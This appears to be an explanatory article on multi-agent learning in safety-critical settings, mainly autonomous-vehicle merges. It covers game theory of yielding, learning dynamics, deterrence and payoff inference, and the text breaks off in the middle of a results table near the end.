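# Learning agents that adapt to each other's incentives in driving and other safety-critical settings

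## How agents with their own goals learn around one another

Multi-agent learning is the study of what happens when several learners act in the same place and each one's results depend on what the others do. Roads are the most familiar example, but the same situation arises with aircraft on a shared approach, robots in a warehouse aisle and cars on a race track. Mistakes in these settings can injure people, so it matters whether a machine that behaves well among drivers who are new to it will still behave well once they get used to it.

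Suppose an automated vehicle (AV), meaning one driven by a computer with no human driving it at the time, is on a motorway on-ramp at rush hour. The ramp ends in 150 metres, and the traffic alongside is crawling with little more than a car's length between bumpers. To merge, the AV needs the driver behind the gap to slow down. That driver wants to keep their place in the queue, but wants much more to avoid a collision.

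An agent is anything that observes, acts and pursues a goal, such as a driver, a pedestrian or a driving program. Each agent has a policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action. An autonomous vehicle's policy is often a neural network, while a person's is a mixture of habit and judgement. An agent's incentive is what it gains or loses by acting one way rather than another. For a trained machine, the incentive is chiefly the reward, a number that its designers attach to outcomes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated drivers +1 for reaching a destination, −1 for hitting something or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning (RL), the program tries actions, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more.

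### The merge as a game

The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov game, in which several agents act in a shared, changing state and each has its own reward. It is a tuple

$$G = \langle N,\ S,\ \{A_i\}_{i \in N},\ P,\ \{r_i\}_{i \in N},\ \gamma \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $N$ is the set of agents: the AV, the driver behind the gap, and anyone else near enough to matter.
- $S$ is the set of possible states. One state $s$ records everything relevant at an instant, such as positions, speeds and how much ramp remains.
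- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, such as braking, accelerating or steering left.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next if the agents take the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in state $s$. Everybody's action goes into it.
- $r_i(s, a)$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives. The subscript matters, because it lets the agents' goals differ.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards against earlier ones.

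Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. (Real agents see only part of the state, and fuller versions of the model add a set of observations for each of them.) Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. What agent $i$ can expect to collect is then

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

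and it depends on $\pi_{-i}$ as much as on the agent's own policy.

If all the $r_i$ are identical, the agents are a team. If they always sum to zero, one agent's gain is another's loss, as in chess. Cornelisse and colleagues describe driving as a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Drivers have their own destinations, but they all need shared expectations to reach them.

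An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The merge can easily have two, one in which the AV waits and the other driver keeps going, and one in which the other driver opens the gap and the AV takes it. Either works if both sides follow it, but if each follows a different one, they may both wait or both go. Such a mismatch could not do much harm in a two-player zero-sum game. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A chess program can therefore become excellent without ever having played its next opponent, but a merging policy has no such guarantee, and how well it performs always depends on how the other drivers behave.

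That company can change. Seen from agent $i$ alone, the world moves according to

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

which averages over what the others are likely to do. If the others change their policies, $P_i$ changes too, although the physics in $P$ is the same as ever. This is non-stationarity, the moving target that an agent faces when the others change while it learns.

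A small change in how other drivers behave can change the AV's best action. In an invented example, a completed merge is worth 1 to the AV, a crash −99, and waiting for a later gap 0.8. If the following driver eases off with probability $q$, and a crash happens whenever that driver does not, then merging now is worth $q - 99(1-q)$, or $100q - 99$. Merging is worth 0.9 at $q = 0.999$, which is better than waiting, but only 0.7 at $q = 0.997$, which is worse. A policy trained among the more patient drivers will keep merging among the less patient ones and crash three times as often, even though nothing about the car has changed.

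*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists non-stationarity among the common weaknesses of independent learning, in which each agent trains on its own observations and ignores the other agents. One standard remedy is to train the agents together, using a component that has access to all their observations and actions and is removed after training. A warehouse operator can do this, but no one can include all the other drivers on a public road in the training.

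### Reacting, learning and being retrained

"Adapting" can mean three rather different things here, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Another agent can react within an encounter without changing its policy $\pi_{-i}$. For example, a driver brakes when an AV starts to move into the gap ahead, because the driver's policy already prescribed braking in that state. An agent can also change its policy by learning over many encounters. After a month of meeting AVs on the same ramp, the driver may have found that closing the gap makes them give way, and so closes it sooner. Lastly, an agent's maker can retrain or retune it, in which case the policy may stay fixed for weeks and then change abruptly in every car of the fleet at about the same time.

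Human road users clearly react to what others do. They also learn, as anyone who has moved to a city with different driving habits knows, but it takes field data to tell how much they have learned about autonomous vehicles in particular.

Developers' own documents indicate fairly clearly that an AV's driving policy reacts on the road and learns elsewhere. The fullest account comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the policy is trained by RL in a simulator, with rewards or penalties for what it does. In the outer loop, an evaluation model called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the improved policy goes through simulation again. The policy reaches the cars only after the company's safety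 process has confirmed "the absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same order of steps (extract data, label it, retrain, simulate, review). According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a safety-relevant software update gets the same kind of readiness analysis as the first deployment, with twelve acceptance criteria.

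Waymo's cars probably don't update themselves in traffic, even though the company describes its Driver as "constantly learning". Waymo says improvements go through simulation and sign-off first, but it never says outright that the onboard network stays fixed between releases. It does update its maps continuously, so a car's information about a junction can change while its way of driving through it stays the same.

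Discussions at the United Nations, where governments negotiate common vehicle rules, also suggest that cars' networks do not keep learning on the road, though they don't prove what any particular car does. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records a session that year at which the carmakers' association OICA discussed online learning (learning while in use) and agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs approval itself. The following year, an expert commenting on CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a joint paper by parts suppliers and carmakers, praised it for setting out good practice in developing, testing, "freezing" and deploying software. Draft UN guidance from the same year, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would bar AI software updates from significantly changing certified functions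 without fresh certification.

Tesla is a partial exception. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance rather than an AV as defined above, because a human driver must stay ready to take over. Version 15 was reaching early-access users in November 2026. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, reports that it uses an owner's parking history to help choose a space, and that it remembers when a driver has twice overridden its slowing for the same speed camera. Its navigation also learns from the routes other Teslas take, for now only at the start and end of a trip. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised in July that the cars would go further, gradually remembering what owners do and adjusting to each one's preferences. 赵 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好*, noted at the time that Tesla had not disclosed whether that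 learning would happen in the car or in the cloud.

This exception may be a small one, because a car can store a remembered preference as a setting without changing its network. Most of the training still draws on pooled data. Tesla's *The Future of Transport* describes driving scenarios from a fleet of over six million vehicles. Nedelea describes adaptation to the car's owner and to other Teslas' routes, but gives no sign that a car learns, from one morning to the next, how the other drivers on its usual ramp respond to it. Still, when a car stops slowing at a certain camera, the people around it encounter slightly different behavior that no new release caused.

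A commuter who meets the same AV model at a merge fifty times can learn how it drives, but the AV's policy stays the same until a new version is released. That version's training data include the commuter's responses to the old one, so over months each side learns from the other, though the AV does so with a delay.

Testing can miss how drivers learn to behave around an AV. In simulations built from plain recordings, the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't respond to the AV, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video replay. Waymo addresses this with closed-loop simulation, in which surrounding vehicles respond when the AV swerves or brakes. Closed-loop simulation does not by itself include drivers who have spent a year learning what they can get away with around the AV, and Waymo's two accounts don't mention simulating such drivers.

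### Where the trouble comes from

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive game where another possible outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. If the AV and the other driver both brake to a halt and wait for each other, that is a conflict even though no one crashes.

How much conflict driving involves is debatable. Hammond and colleagues treat two AVs on the same road as having very nearly the same goal, since a collision would harm both far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit either. Cornelisse and colleagues stress the vehicles' individual destinations. Both descriptions seem right, at different scales. The vehicles' interests agree almost completely on avoiding a collision but conflict over who goes first, which has to be settled at every merge. A reward function can also go wrong gradually on who goes first, by penalising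 delay slightly too heavily.

Agents can share a goal but follow conflicting conventions. Driving on the left or the right is safe if everyone does the same, but mixing the two is deadly. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar conflict with language models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left, and had a vision model describe road scenes to both. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. These were old text models working from written descriptions, and the two conventions would rarely meet on one real road, so the results don't measure failure rates in actual traffic. They do show that each model can follow its training and the pair can still do worse because of it. Conventions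 can also arise without anyone choosing them. Policies trained by self-play, where copies of the policy control the other cars, may settle on what Cornelisse and colleagues call "alien" conventions, which work among the copies but are incompatible with people.

Hammond and colleagues expect failures of convention to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling each other, at least where there is time to communicate, which there may not be during a merge. But they warn that conflict may get worse as agents become more capable, because they also get better at pursuing their own side of a disagreement.

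Goals can also change after training. A developer may decide that its cars have been too timid, a passenger may be late for a flight, or a delivery firm may start paying its drivers per delivery. A frozen policy does not use its reward function on the road, so it keeps the behaviour that suited the old reward and the expectations about others that it learned in training. Hu and colleagues report that many methods designed for large numbers of agents lose performance or become unstable when objectives shift. They also note that a policy described as "robust" because it tolerates a lot of random noise may still fail when a partner's convention or the reward structure changes.

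### Accidents without a fault

A crash can therefore happen without any part failing. For example, drivers near a ramp might learn over a year that AVs back off when someone closes the gap. To keep its cars from getting stranded at the end of ramps, the manufacturer releases a version that holds its course, after testing it against simulated drivers who ease off when a car merges. On the first morning, a commuter closes the gap, expecting the AV to back off, and the AV merges anyway. The two could then collide even though every sensor works and the software does what its designers intended. Each policy was a sensible response to the other side's old behaviour, but the two together are not an equilibrium.

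Reaching an equilibrium would not necessarily make the agents safe, because an equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If every driver saves a few seconds by leaving a shorter gap, and much of the added risk falls on other people, then everyone leaving short gaps can be an equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues point out that when AI agents serve different people, getting each agent to do what its user wants does not prevent conflict between users whose interests diverge. They also note that when several agents are learning at once, it can be hard to tell whose action caused a bad result. A developer that retrains on near misses may therefore correct the wrong behaviour.

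Researchers have studied these problems using several kinds of evidence. They can use game theory to work out which behaviour is stable for given payoffs, but not to find the payoffs on a real ramp. In simulation, they can change one incentive and run the same merge thousands of times, but the drivers are also models. Robot experiments add real sensors and physics, usually on a small scale. In field studies, researchers observe real people around real AVs, but have difficulty separating what those people learned from everything else that changed in the meantime. Literature reviews help identify what nobody has tested. Mathematical safety guarantees depend on assumptions about other road users. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, must justify those assumptions for a particular road, including after other drivers have had a year to learn.

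## Game theory of two road users who learn when to yield

In the simplest version of the merge, one AV and one human driver reach the same gap at the same time, and each can either go or yield. Going while the other yields gives a payoff of 1, the value of not having to wait, and yielding gives 0. If both go, they collide, and the AV loses $C_A$ while the human loses $C_H$. Game theorists call this chicken, after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

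| | AV goes | AV yields |
|---|---|---|
| Human goes | $-C_H,\ -C_A$ | $1,\ 0$ |
| Human yields | $0,\ 1$ | $0,\ 0$ |

(The human's payoff comes first in each cell.)

The merge's two equilibria, with one side going and the other yielding, involve no randomness. Whoever is yielding could only swap a wait for a crash. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side goes some of the time at random. Let the human go with probability $p$ and the AV with probability $q$. Going earns the AV $(1-p) - pC_A$ on average and yielding earns it 0, so it has no reason to prefer either when

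$$1 - (1+C_A)\,p = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^* = \frac{1}{1+C_A}$$

The same sum for the human gives $q^* = 1/(1+C_H)$.

Suppose $C_H = 49$ and $C_A = 199$. The AV's loss could well be larger, because its maker may be liable for every crash. Maclean's reported in *the war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* that some carmakers, including Volvo and Google, had volunteered to accept liability for any collision involving their vehicles. With these numbers, the AV goes 2% of the time and the human 0.5%, so they collide in $0.02 \times 0.005$ of their encounters, or 1 in 10,000. Both yield in 97.5% of encounters. Each side's average payoff is exactly 0, the same as if it always yielded.

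Oddly, each side's rate of going at this equilibrium depends on the *other* side's losses. The human's rate, $p^*$, is the one at which the AV does equally well by going or yielding, so the human's own losses don't affect it. If the AV's loss rises tenfold, to 1,999, then under the formula the AV still goes 2% of the time and the human goes a tenth as often. Nobody would expect that on a real road, and if the two sides learn, the opposite happens. Just after the change, the human still goes 0.5% of the time, so the AV's expected payoff from going is $1 - 2000 \times 0.005 = -9$. The AV goes less often, its rate drops below 2%, and the human then does better by going than by yielding.

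### What happens when both sides learn

A standard model of learning here is the replicator dynamic, borrowed from evolutionary biology, in which an action becomes more common in proportion to how much better than average it does. *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps* (2026) uses it for a crowd of drivers who each adjust their own lane choice with nobody coordinating them. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) writes out a pair of such equations for an AV and another vehicle at a merge. For the game above they are

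$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,[\,1 - (1+C_H)\,q\,], \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)\,[\,1 - (1+C_A)\,p\,]$$

where $p$ can be one driver's habit or the share of drivers who go. Each square bracket is the advantage of going over yielding. In gradient dynamics, where each side nudges its probability in whichever direction raises its own expected payoff, the brackets stand alone without the $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$ in front. Away from the extremes the directions of movement are the same.

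At the mixed equilibrium both brackets are zero and nothing moves. But let the human go slightly more often than 0.5%. The AV's bracket turns negative, its rate slips below 2%, the human's bracket turns positive, and the human goes more often still. The matrix that describes small deviations is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -p^*(1-p^*)(1+C_H) \\ -q^*(1-q^*)(1+C_A) & 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.25 \\ -3.92 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

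and its eigenvalues are about $+0.99$ and $-0.99$. A positive eigenvalue means that some small deviations grow, so the equilibrium is unstable.

If both sides start by going 1% of the time, the human's bracket is $1 - 50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ and the AV's is $1 - 200 \times 0.01 = -1$. The human therefore goes more often and the AV less often, and each change strengthens the other until the human always goes and the AV always yields. The two sides respond differently because going is worthwhile for the human as long as the AV goes less than 2% of the time, while the corresponding threshold for the AV is 0.5%. The reverse outcome is possible, but the AV has to start out going more often than the human, for example at 5% against 0.1%. Under gradient dynamics with equal step sizes, the human ends up going whenever $q < 0.01 + 2p$ at the start, where $p$ and $q$ are the rates at which the human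 and the AV go. This includes every start at which the two rates are equal.

This instability extends beyond chicken. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) cites a 2020 proof by Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues that, for a large family of learning rules in games with finitely many actions, only equilibria in which no player randomizes can be stable and attract nearby play.

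### The price of a threat

If the AV always yields, $q = 0$ and the bracketed term in the human's equation is 1, no matter how severe a collision would be. The share of drivers who go rises from 1% to 50% in 4.6 units of model time, and to 99% after another 4.6. Drivers also learn to go, though more slowly, if the AV goes occasionally but less than 2% of the time.

An AV that goes too rarely to deter other road users therefore has more collisions than one that always yields. If it goes 1% of the time, everybody eventually learns to go against it, and from then on 1 encounter in 100 ends in a collision. An AV that always yields has no collisions in this model.

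To deter people from pushing in, the AV has to go more than 2% of the time, and it will hit some of them while they are learning. If 90% of drivers already push in when the maker releases a version that goes 4% of the time, 3.6% of encounters end in a collision at first, which is 360 times the rate at the mixed equilibrium. It takes about 7.5 time units for the share of drivers who push in to fall below 0.5%, the point at which going starts to give the AV a better payoff than yielding. Drivers learn faster from a firmer version, and at 8% the total number of collisions drops by a third. Even a version that always went would cause about half as many collisions as the 4% one, because drivers in the model learn only from payoffs and so need collisions to learn to yield. Choosing actions for their effect on what another learner will learn is called opponent shaping. Real drivers might also learn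 from a near miss or a news report, which would reduce the number of collisions needed.

### Millard-Ball's argument

The prediction that people will learn to push in front of AVs goes back to Adam Millard-Ball, a transport planner and economist then at the University of California, Santa Cruz. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarised a journal article about pedestrians that later work usually cites as 2018. On most streets today, pedestrians wait for cars even where they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or not looking and the pedestrian has far more to lose. In the notation above, $C_H$ is so large for a pedestrian that even a very small $q$ keeps them on the kerb, and inattentive drivers unintentionally create that $q$. An AV removes it because it is never drunk or distracted and it obeys the law, so people can cross "with impunity"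 as long as the AV has room to brake.

He expected AVs to be slow in dense city centres as a result, and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. He also doubted that AVs would be considerate to one another, since each could cut in knowing that the other would brake. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the three futures he sketched: pedestrians take over the centre, governments respond with fines and fences, or people keep driving themselves because it is quicker. In an interview with the mapping company HERE, *Can pedestrians rule the roads?*, he called the model "certainly not a prediction", since several outcomes are possible. The model assumes that pedestrians know the car will stop and that nothing else holds them back.

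Pedestrians may not know which cars will stop. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that Millard-Ball himself raised this objection, noting that people can't always tell which cars are driving themselves during a slow rollout. If human drivers fail to stop 5% of the time and AVs never do, a pedestrian with a loss of 49 who can't tell them apart should keep waiting until AVs make up more than 60% of traffic, when the overall failure rate falls below 2%. If everyone comes from a single population with the same loss $C$ and cannot tell who is who, the replicator equation becomes $dp/dt = p(1-p)[1-(1+C)p]$, and the mixed equilibrium is stable. It loses that stability once people can treat AVs as a separate group. Many robotaxis are currently easy to spot by their sensors, so this uncertainty probably won't keep pedestrians from taking advantage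 of AVs for as long as it might seem.

Millard-Ball himself discussed law as a remedy. If offenders are fined $F$ with probability $c$, their expected reward for going falls from 1 to $1 - cF$, so people stop pushing in front of even a fully passive AV once $cF$ exceeds 1. If police catch one offender in 500, the fine has to exceed 500 times the value of the delay the offender avoids. AVs record their surroundings, which could make $c$ much larger. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a cyclist at a zebra crossing who can wait, dismount and walk, or ride across. Without a fine, the cyclist rides and the AV stops. With a fine of 15, the only equilibrium is that the cyclist waits and the AV goes. The fine alone would not have stopped the cyclist from riding, because it cuts the payoff for riding across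 in front of a stopped AV from 20 to 5, which is still more than the original payoff of 3 for waiting there. The cyclist waits because Michieli and Badia also raised the payoff for waiting to 15, on the grounds that it was now the correct behaviour.

Courtesy lowers the payoff from pushing in, much as a fine would. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) models this by letting players care about what the others expect of them, and always finds an equilibrium in which the vehicle keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) offers some evidence of how much courtesy people extend to a machine, from an online game in which a person and a virtual self-driving car meet at a one-lane bridge. Players earned 13 cents a round, less a cent for every two seconds they took. About 15% of them never pushed in when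 the car had the right of way. Those who did mostly knew they were being unfair. In the group whose car always backed off, only 32% called their own driving fair, while 91% said the car's was. Players had small sums at stake and nobody could get hurt, so the percentages won't carry over to roads, but in this game a sense of unfairness did little to restrain people.

Cooper and colleagues ran the game mainly to test what happens when the same two parties keep meeting. By the folk theorem, a classic result about repeated games, the threat of punishment in later rounds can sustain cooperation that a single round could not. The punishment need not be a collision. Their car looked for the policy that was best for itself while holding the human's earnings in the round to a cap $\theta$:

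$$\max_{\pi_A}\ V_A(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_B(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \le \theta$$

Here $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the car's and the human's expected earnings, and $M(\pi_A)$ is the human's best reply to the car's policy. With $\theta$ set at 2 cents, the car responded to each offence in the next round by driving onto the bridge and blocking it for 18 seconds while honking. Among players who pushed in once, all 16 in the control group did so again, compared with 17 of the 31 who met the punishing car.

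That is a large effect for a delay that hurts no one. But on a public road, the car would have to meet the same driver again soon and recognise them, and blocking one offender would also block everyone queuing behind. The repetition is also uneven, because a commuter keeps meeting the same driving policy while each car mostly meets strangers.

Delay also carries a penalty for the AV. But in the model, if people always go, the AV loses 199 by going, so it would go only if waiting were worse than 199 ordinary delays. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of work on pedestrians and AVs, describes how an AV that always yields makes no progress in a busy area if every pedestrian exploits it. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

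The review favours a small credible threat as the remedy, an idea that comes from a model called Sequential Chicken. Two players approach a crossing point square by square, choosing a slow or fast speed at each turn, and the solution works backwards from the collision. Both become more likely to slow down as they get closer, but never certain to. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) showed that if the players can signal only through their positions, optimal play must include some chance of a collision. A regulator seems unlikely to approve a car that relies on this risk. A milder version replaces the collision with an unpleasantly close pass. If the pedestrian's penalty is 4 instead of 49, the AV has to refuse to yield more than 20% of the time to deter people, and in principle nobody gets hurt. But the AV must then never let a close pass become a collision,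 even when the pedestrian trips.

### Many learners at once

With more road users, learning may not settle down. For example, drivers at a junction break the rules when the police are away, the police come when enough drivers break the rules, drivers then behave, and the police leave. In chicken, a deviation from equilibrium reinforces itself, but here it provokes a response that reverses it. The two off-diagonal entries of the matrix have opposite signs, so the eigenvalues are imaginary and play circles the equilibrium instead of moving towards or away from it. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that such a cycle of best responses, combined with fast enough learning, is sufficient to prevent convergence. Play then follows a stable cycle or becomes chaotic.

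*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) proves that in games with two players and two actions each, gradient learners either reach an equilibrium or earn the payoffs of one on average. An average payoff gives little assurance of safety, because the harm can be concentrated in certain periods. If police and drivers keep cycling through the same strategies for years, pedestrians are injured in the months when the police are away.

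Even a better learning rule would face limits, because road users can see what others do but not what they gain or lose by it. A rule that uses only one's own payoffs and the observed play is called uncoupled. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) collects the theorems that limit such rules. An uncoupled rule that is deterministic, has no memory and does not change over time cannot converge to equilibrium in general. Two periods of memory and some randomness are enough for play to settle on a non-random equilibrium where one exists. However, this amounts to trying actions at random until everyone is content, which is poorly suited to deciding who goes first at a junction.

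Uncoupled learners that avoid regret do reach a weaker target, the coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint behaviour, like the one a traffic light produces, in which no one would gain by opting out in advance. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, report that after seven decades of attempts nobody knows a rule that is quick to compute at each step and reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. They conjecture that none exists, unless a standard assumption about computational difficulty is false. Known convergence proofs typically require games with special structure, and the type most relevant to traffic is the potential game.

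### Markov potential games

In a potential game a single function keeps score for everybody. Whenever one agent changes its policy, its own expected reward changes by exactly as much as the shared function $\Phi$ does:

$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

When a game has a potential function, agents who each increase their own reward also increase that shared function, so they can't cycle. A game in which a crowd chooses between two options always has one. In the weaving-ramp model, drivers either stay in their lane or bypass. Adding up the cost difference between these options gives the potential, which is used to prove which splits of traffic are stable.

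Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, ask when a whole Markov game of driving has a potential. Their answer has one condition on the physics and one on the rewards. Each vehicle's motion must depend only on its own steering and acceleration. Each vehicle's reward must have the form

$$r_i = \alpha_i\, r_i^{\text{self}}(s_i, a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} \beta_{ij}\, r_{ij}(s_i, s_j, a_i, a_j), \qquad r_{ij} = r_{ji}$$

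The first term covers private aims, such as a steady speed or a smooth ride. The second is a set of penalties, such as for getting too close, that each pair of vehicles shares equally. By the theorem, the game has a potential if both conditions hold. An existing result then guarantees that the agents converge to an equilibrium if each follows its own gradient.

The equal sharing matters because the algebra works only if $\beta_{ij} = \beta_{ji}$, although Yan and Liu allow the weights $\beta_{ij}$ to be any numbers. In the game of chicken, this condition would require $C_A = C_H$, but the two values are 199 and 49. With two players, measuring the human's payoffs in units of 50 and the AV's in units of 200 makes the game symmetric enough to have a potential without changing either player's preferences. That is why the worked example settles. With a pedestrian, a car and a lorry, each pair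 may need a different conversion, and there may be no single choice of units that works for all three pairs.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the other vehicles' trajectories stay the same when one vehicle changes its behaviour. This holds if drivers fix their plans in advance, but not if they react to each other, which Yan and Liu allow by defining policies as functions of the whole traffic state. For example, if the following driver brakes whenever the AV moves over, the AV's merge makes that driver's ride less smooth. This lowers $\Phi$ but not the AV's own reward, so the two sides of the equation no longer match. Merging in dense traffic depends on such reactions, so the guarantee appears much narrower than the theorem suggests.

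Their experiments also do not test whether separate learners converge. They trained one network, shared by all nine vehicles, directly on the common potential. In 500 simulated merges, the resulting policy had no collisions when the surrounding cars used the same policy or a standard car-following rule. When the surrounding cars held a constant speed and did not react to others, it collided in 15.4 of the 500 merges on average. A policy trained the ordinary way, as a lone learner among rule-following cars, also had no collisions in the first two conditions and averaged 15.6 in the third. The results differed clearly only on recorded motorway traffic, where the lone learner collided in 3.6 of 100 merges and the shared policy in none.

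Even if the agents' learning converged, the equilibrium they reached in chicken would depend on where learning started, because "human goes, AV yields" and its reverse are both local maxima of the potential function.

### Where the payoffs come from

This analysis takes the payoffs as given. The 49 and 199 above are invented, and so are the 500s and 15s of Michieli and Badia, who write that their values still need support from real data. Such a model can show that a car that always yields will lose to people who learn this, if going saves time and nothing else deters them. It can't predict whether people on a particular road will take weeks or decades to learn it, or whether they will bother to.

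One better approach is to infer payoffs from behaviour. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) sorts lane changes by AVs and human drivers into cooperative and defecting ones, estimates each kind's payoff to the parties, and uses these payoffs to model how behaviour evolves as AVs become more common. The researchers still have to decide what counts as a benefit.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, estimated how large a penalty pedestrians assign to a collision, measured in seconds of their own time. They had 27 volunteers each cross 20 times in front of a real automated vehicle (AV) that played Sequential Chicken, and found that a crash penalty of 3 seconds best explained when people gave way. Soni and Fox had programmed the vehicle to assume 100 seconds, and they would expect something like millions in real traffic. The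 estimate was probably this low because the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, a passenger could cut its power at any moment, and the model counted a near miss as a crash. The size of the penalty determines how often the AV must refuse to yield to deter pedestrians. If a pedestrian loses one second by yielding, the AV must refuse more than a quarter of the time when the penalty is 3 seconds, but only once in a million encounters when it is a million seconds.

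## Algorithms that infer or influence another agent's goals

Soni and Fox estimated a single penalty from 540 crossings. An AV merging from a ramp has only a few seconds to observe one driver, but it needs to know less: whether that driver would rather keep the gap or open it. Some algorithms estimate this preference from the driver's movements. Others choose the AV's movements to influence what the driver does next, or what the driver learns to do over many merges.

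### From actions back to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded behaviour to look for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. A driver who doesn't brake for a merging car may be in a hurry or may not have seen it.

Probabilities make the problem manageable. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, assume that a driver with goal $\varphi$ picks a course of action $u$ with probability

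$$P(u \mid \varphi) \propto \exp\big(G(u, \varphi)\big)$$

where $G$ is the total utility that the action would bring a driver with that goal. Good actions are then likely and poor ones are possible but rare. In traffic, $G$ also depends on what the AV does, so the AV has to solve a small game for every candidate goal. Roboticists call this an inverse game. It runs as a loop:

1. Observe the other car's position and speed.
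2. For each candidate goal, work out what a driver with that goal would have done.
3. Raise the probability of the goals whose predictions came closest.
4. Plan the AV's next few seconds using the new estimate, carry out the first step, and start again.

*Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts* (2018) uses about the simplest version of this approach, with only two candidate types of driver. At each step, the controller predicts the other car's actions from the type it currently rates as more likely, uses that prediction to plan its own actions, and then raises the probability of whichever type better matched what the car did.

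### Social value orientation

Schwarting and colleagues reduce the unknown part of a driver's goal to one angle. Psychologists call it social value orientation (SVO), and it describes how someone weighs their own reward against another person's:

$$U = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

A driver with an angle of 0° is egoistic and ignores the other's reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weighs both rewards equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and counts only the other's. A driver with a negative angle is competitive because they gain from the other's loss.

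Suppose the driver behind the gap can either open it, which lowers their own reward by 1 and raises the merging car's by 3, or hold their speed, which changes neither reward. At $\varphi = 0°$, opening the gap is worth $1 \times (-1) + 0 \times 3 = -1$, so the driver holds their speed. At 45°, it is worth $0.71 \times (-1) + 0.71 \times 3 \approx 1.41$, so the driver opens the gap. The driver switches at $\tan\varphi = 1/3$, or about 18°, so even a fairly selfish driver would let the car in with these rewards.

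Under the exponential rule, the egoistic driver eases off to open the gap 27% of the time and the prosocial one 80%. If the AV starts with even odds on the two angles and sees the driver ease off once, the probability that the driver is prosocial (45°) rises to 0.75. A second easing-off raises it to 0.90. But even an AV that was certain of the angle would expect this driver to hold speed one time in five, and in the invented merge at the start, merging beat waiting only if the driver eased off more than 99.8% of the time. (Multiplying all the rewards by five would raise the prosocial driver's rate to 99.9%, and data are needed to determine which scale is right.) The estimate is good enough for deciding whether to start edging over, but it is a poor reason to commit to the merge.

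Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 merges from recordings of human drivers on US Highway 101. They learned the drivers' reward functions from the same dataset by inverse RL, and compared four ways of modelling the other car:

| Model of the other driver | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
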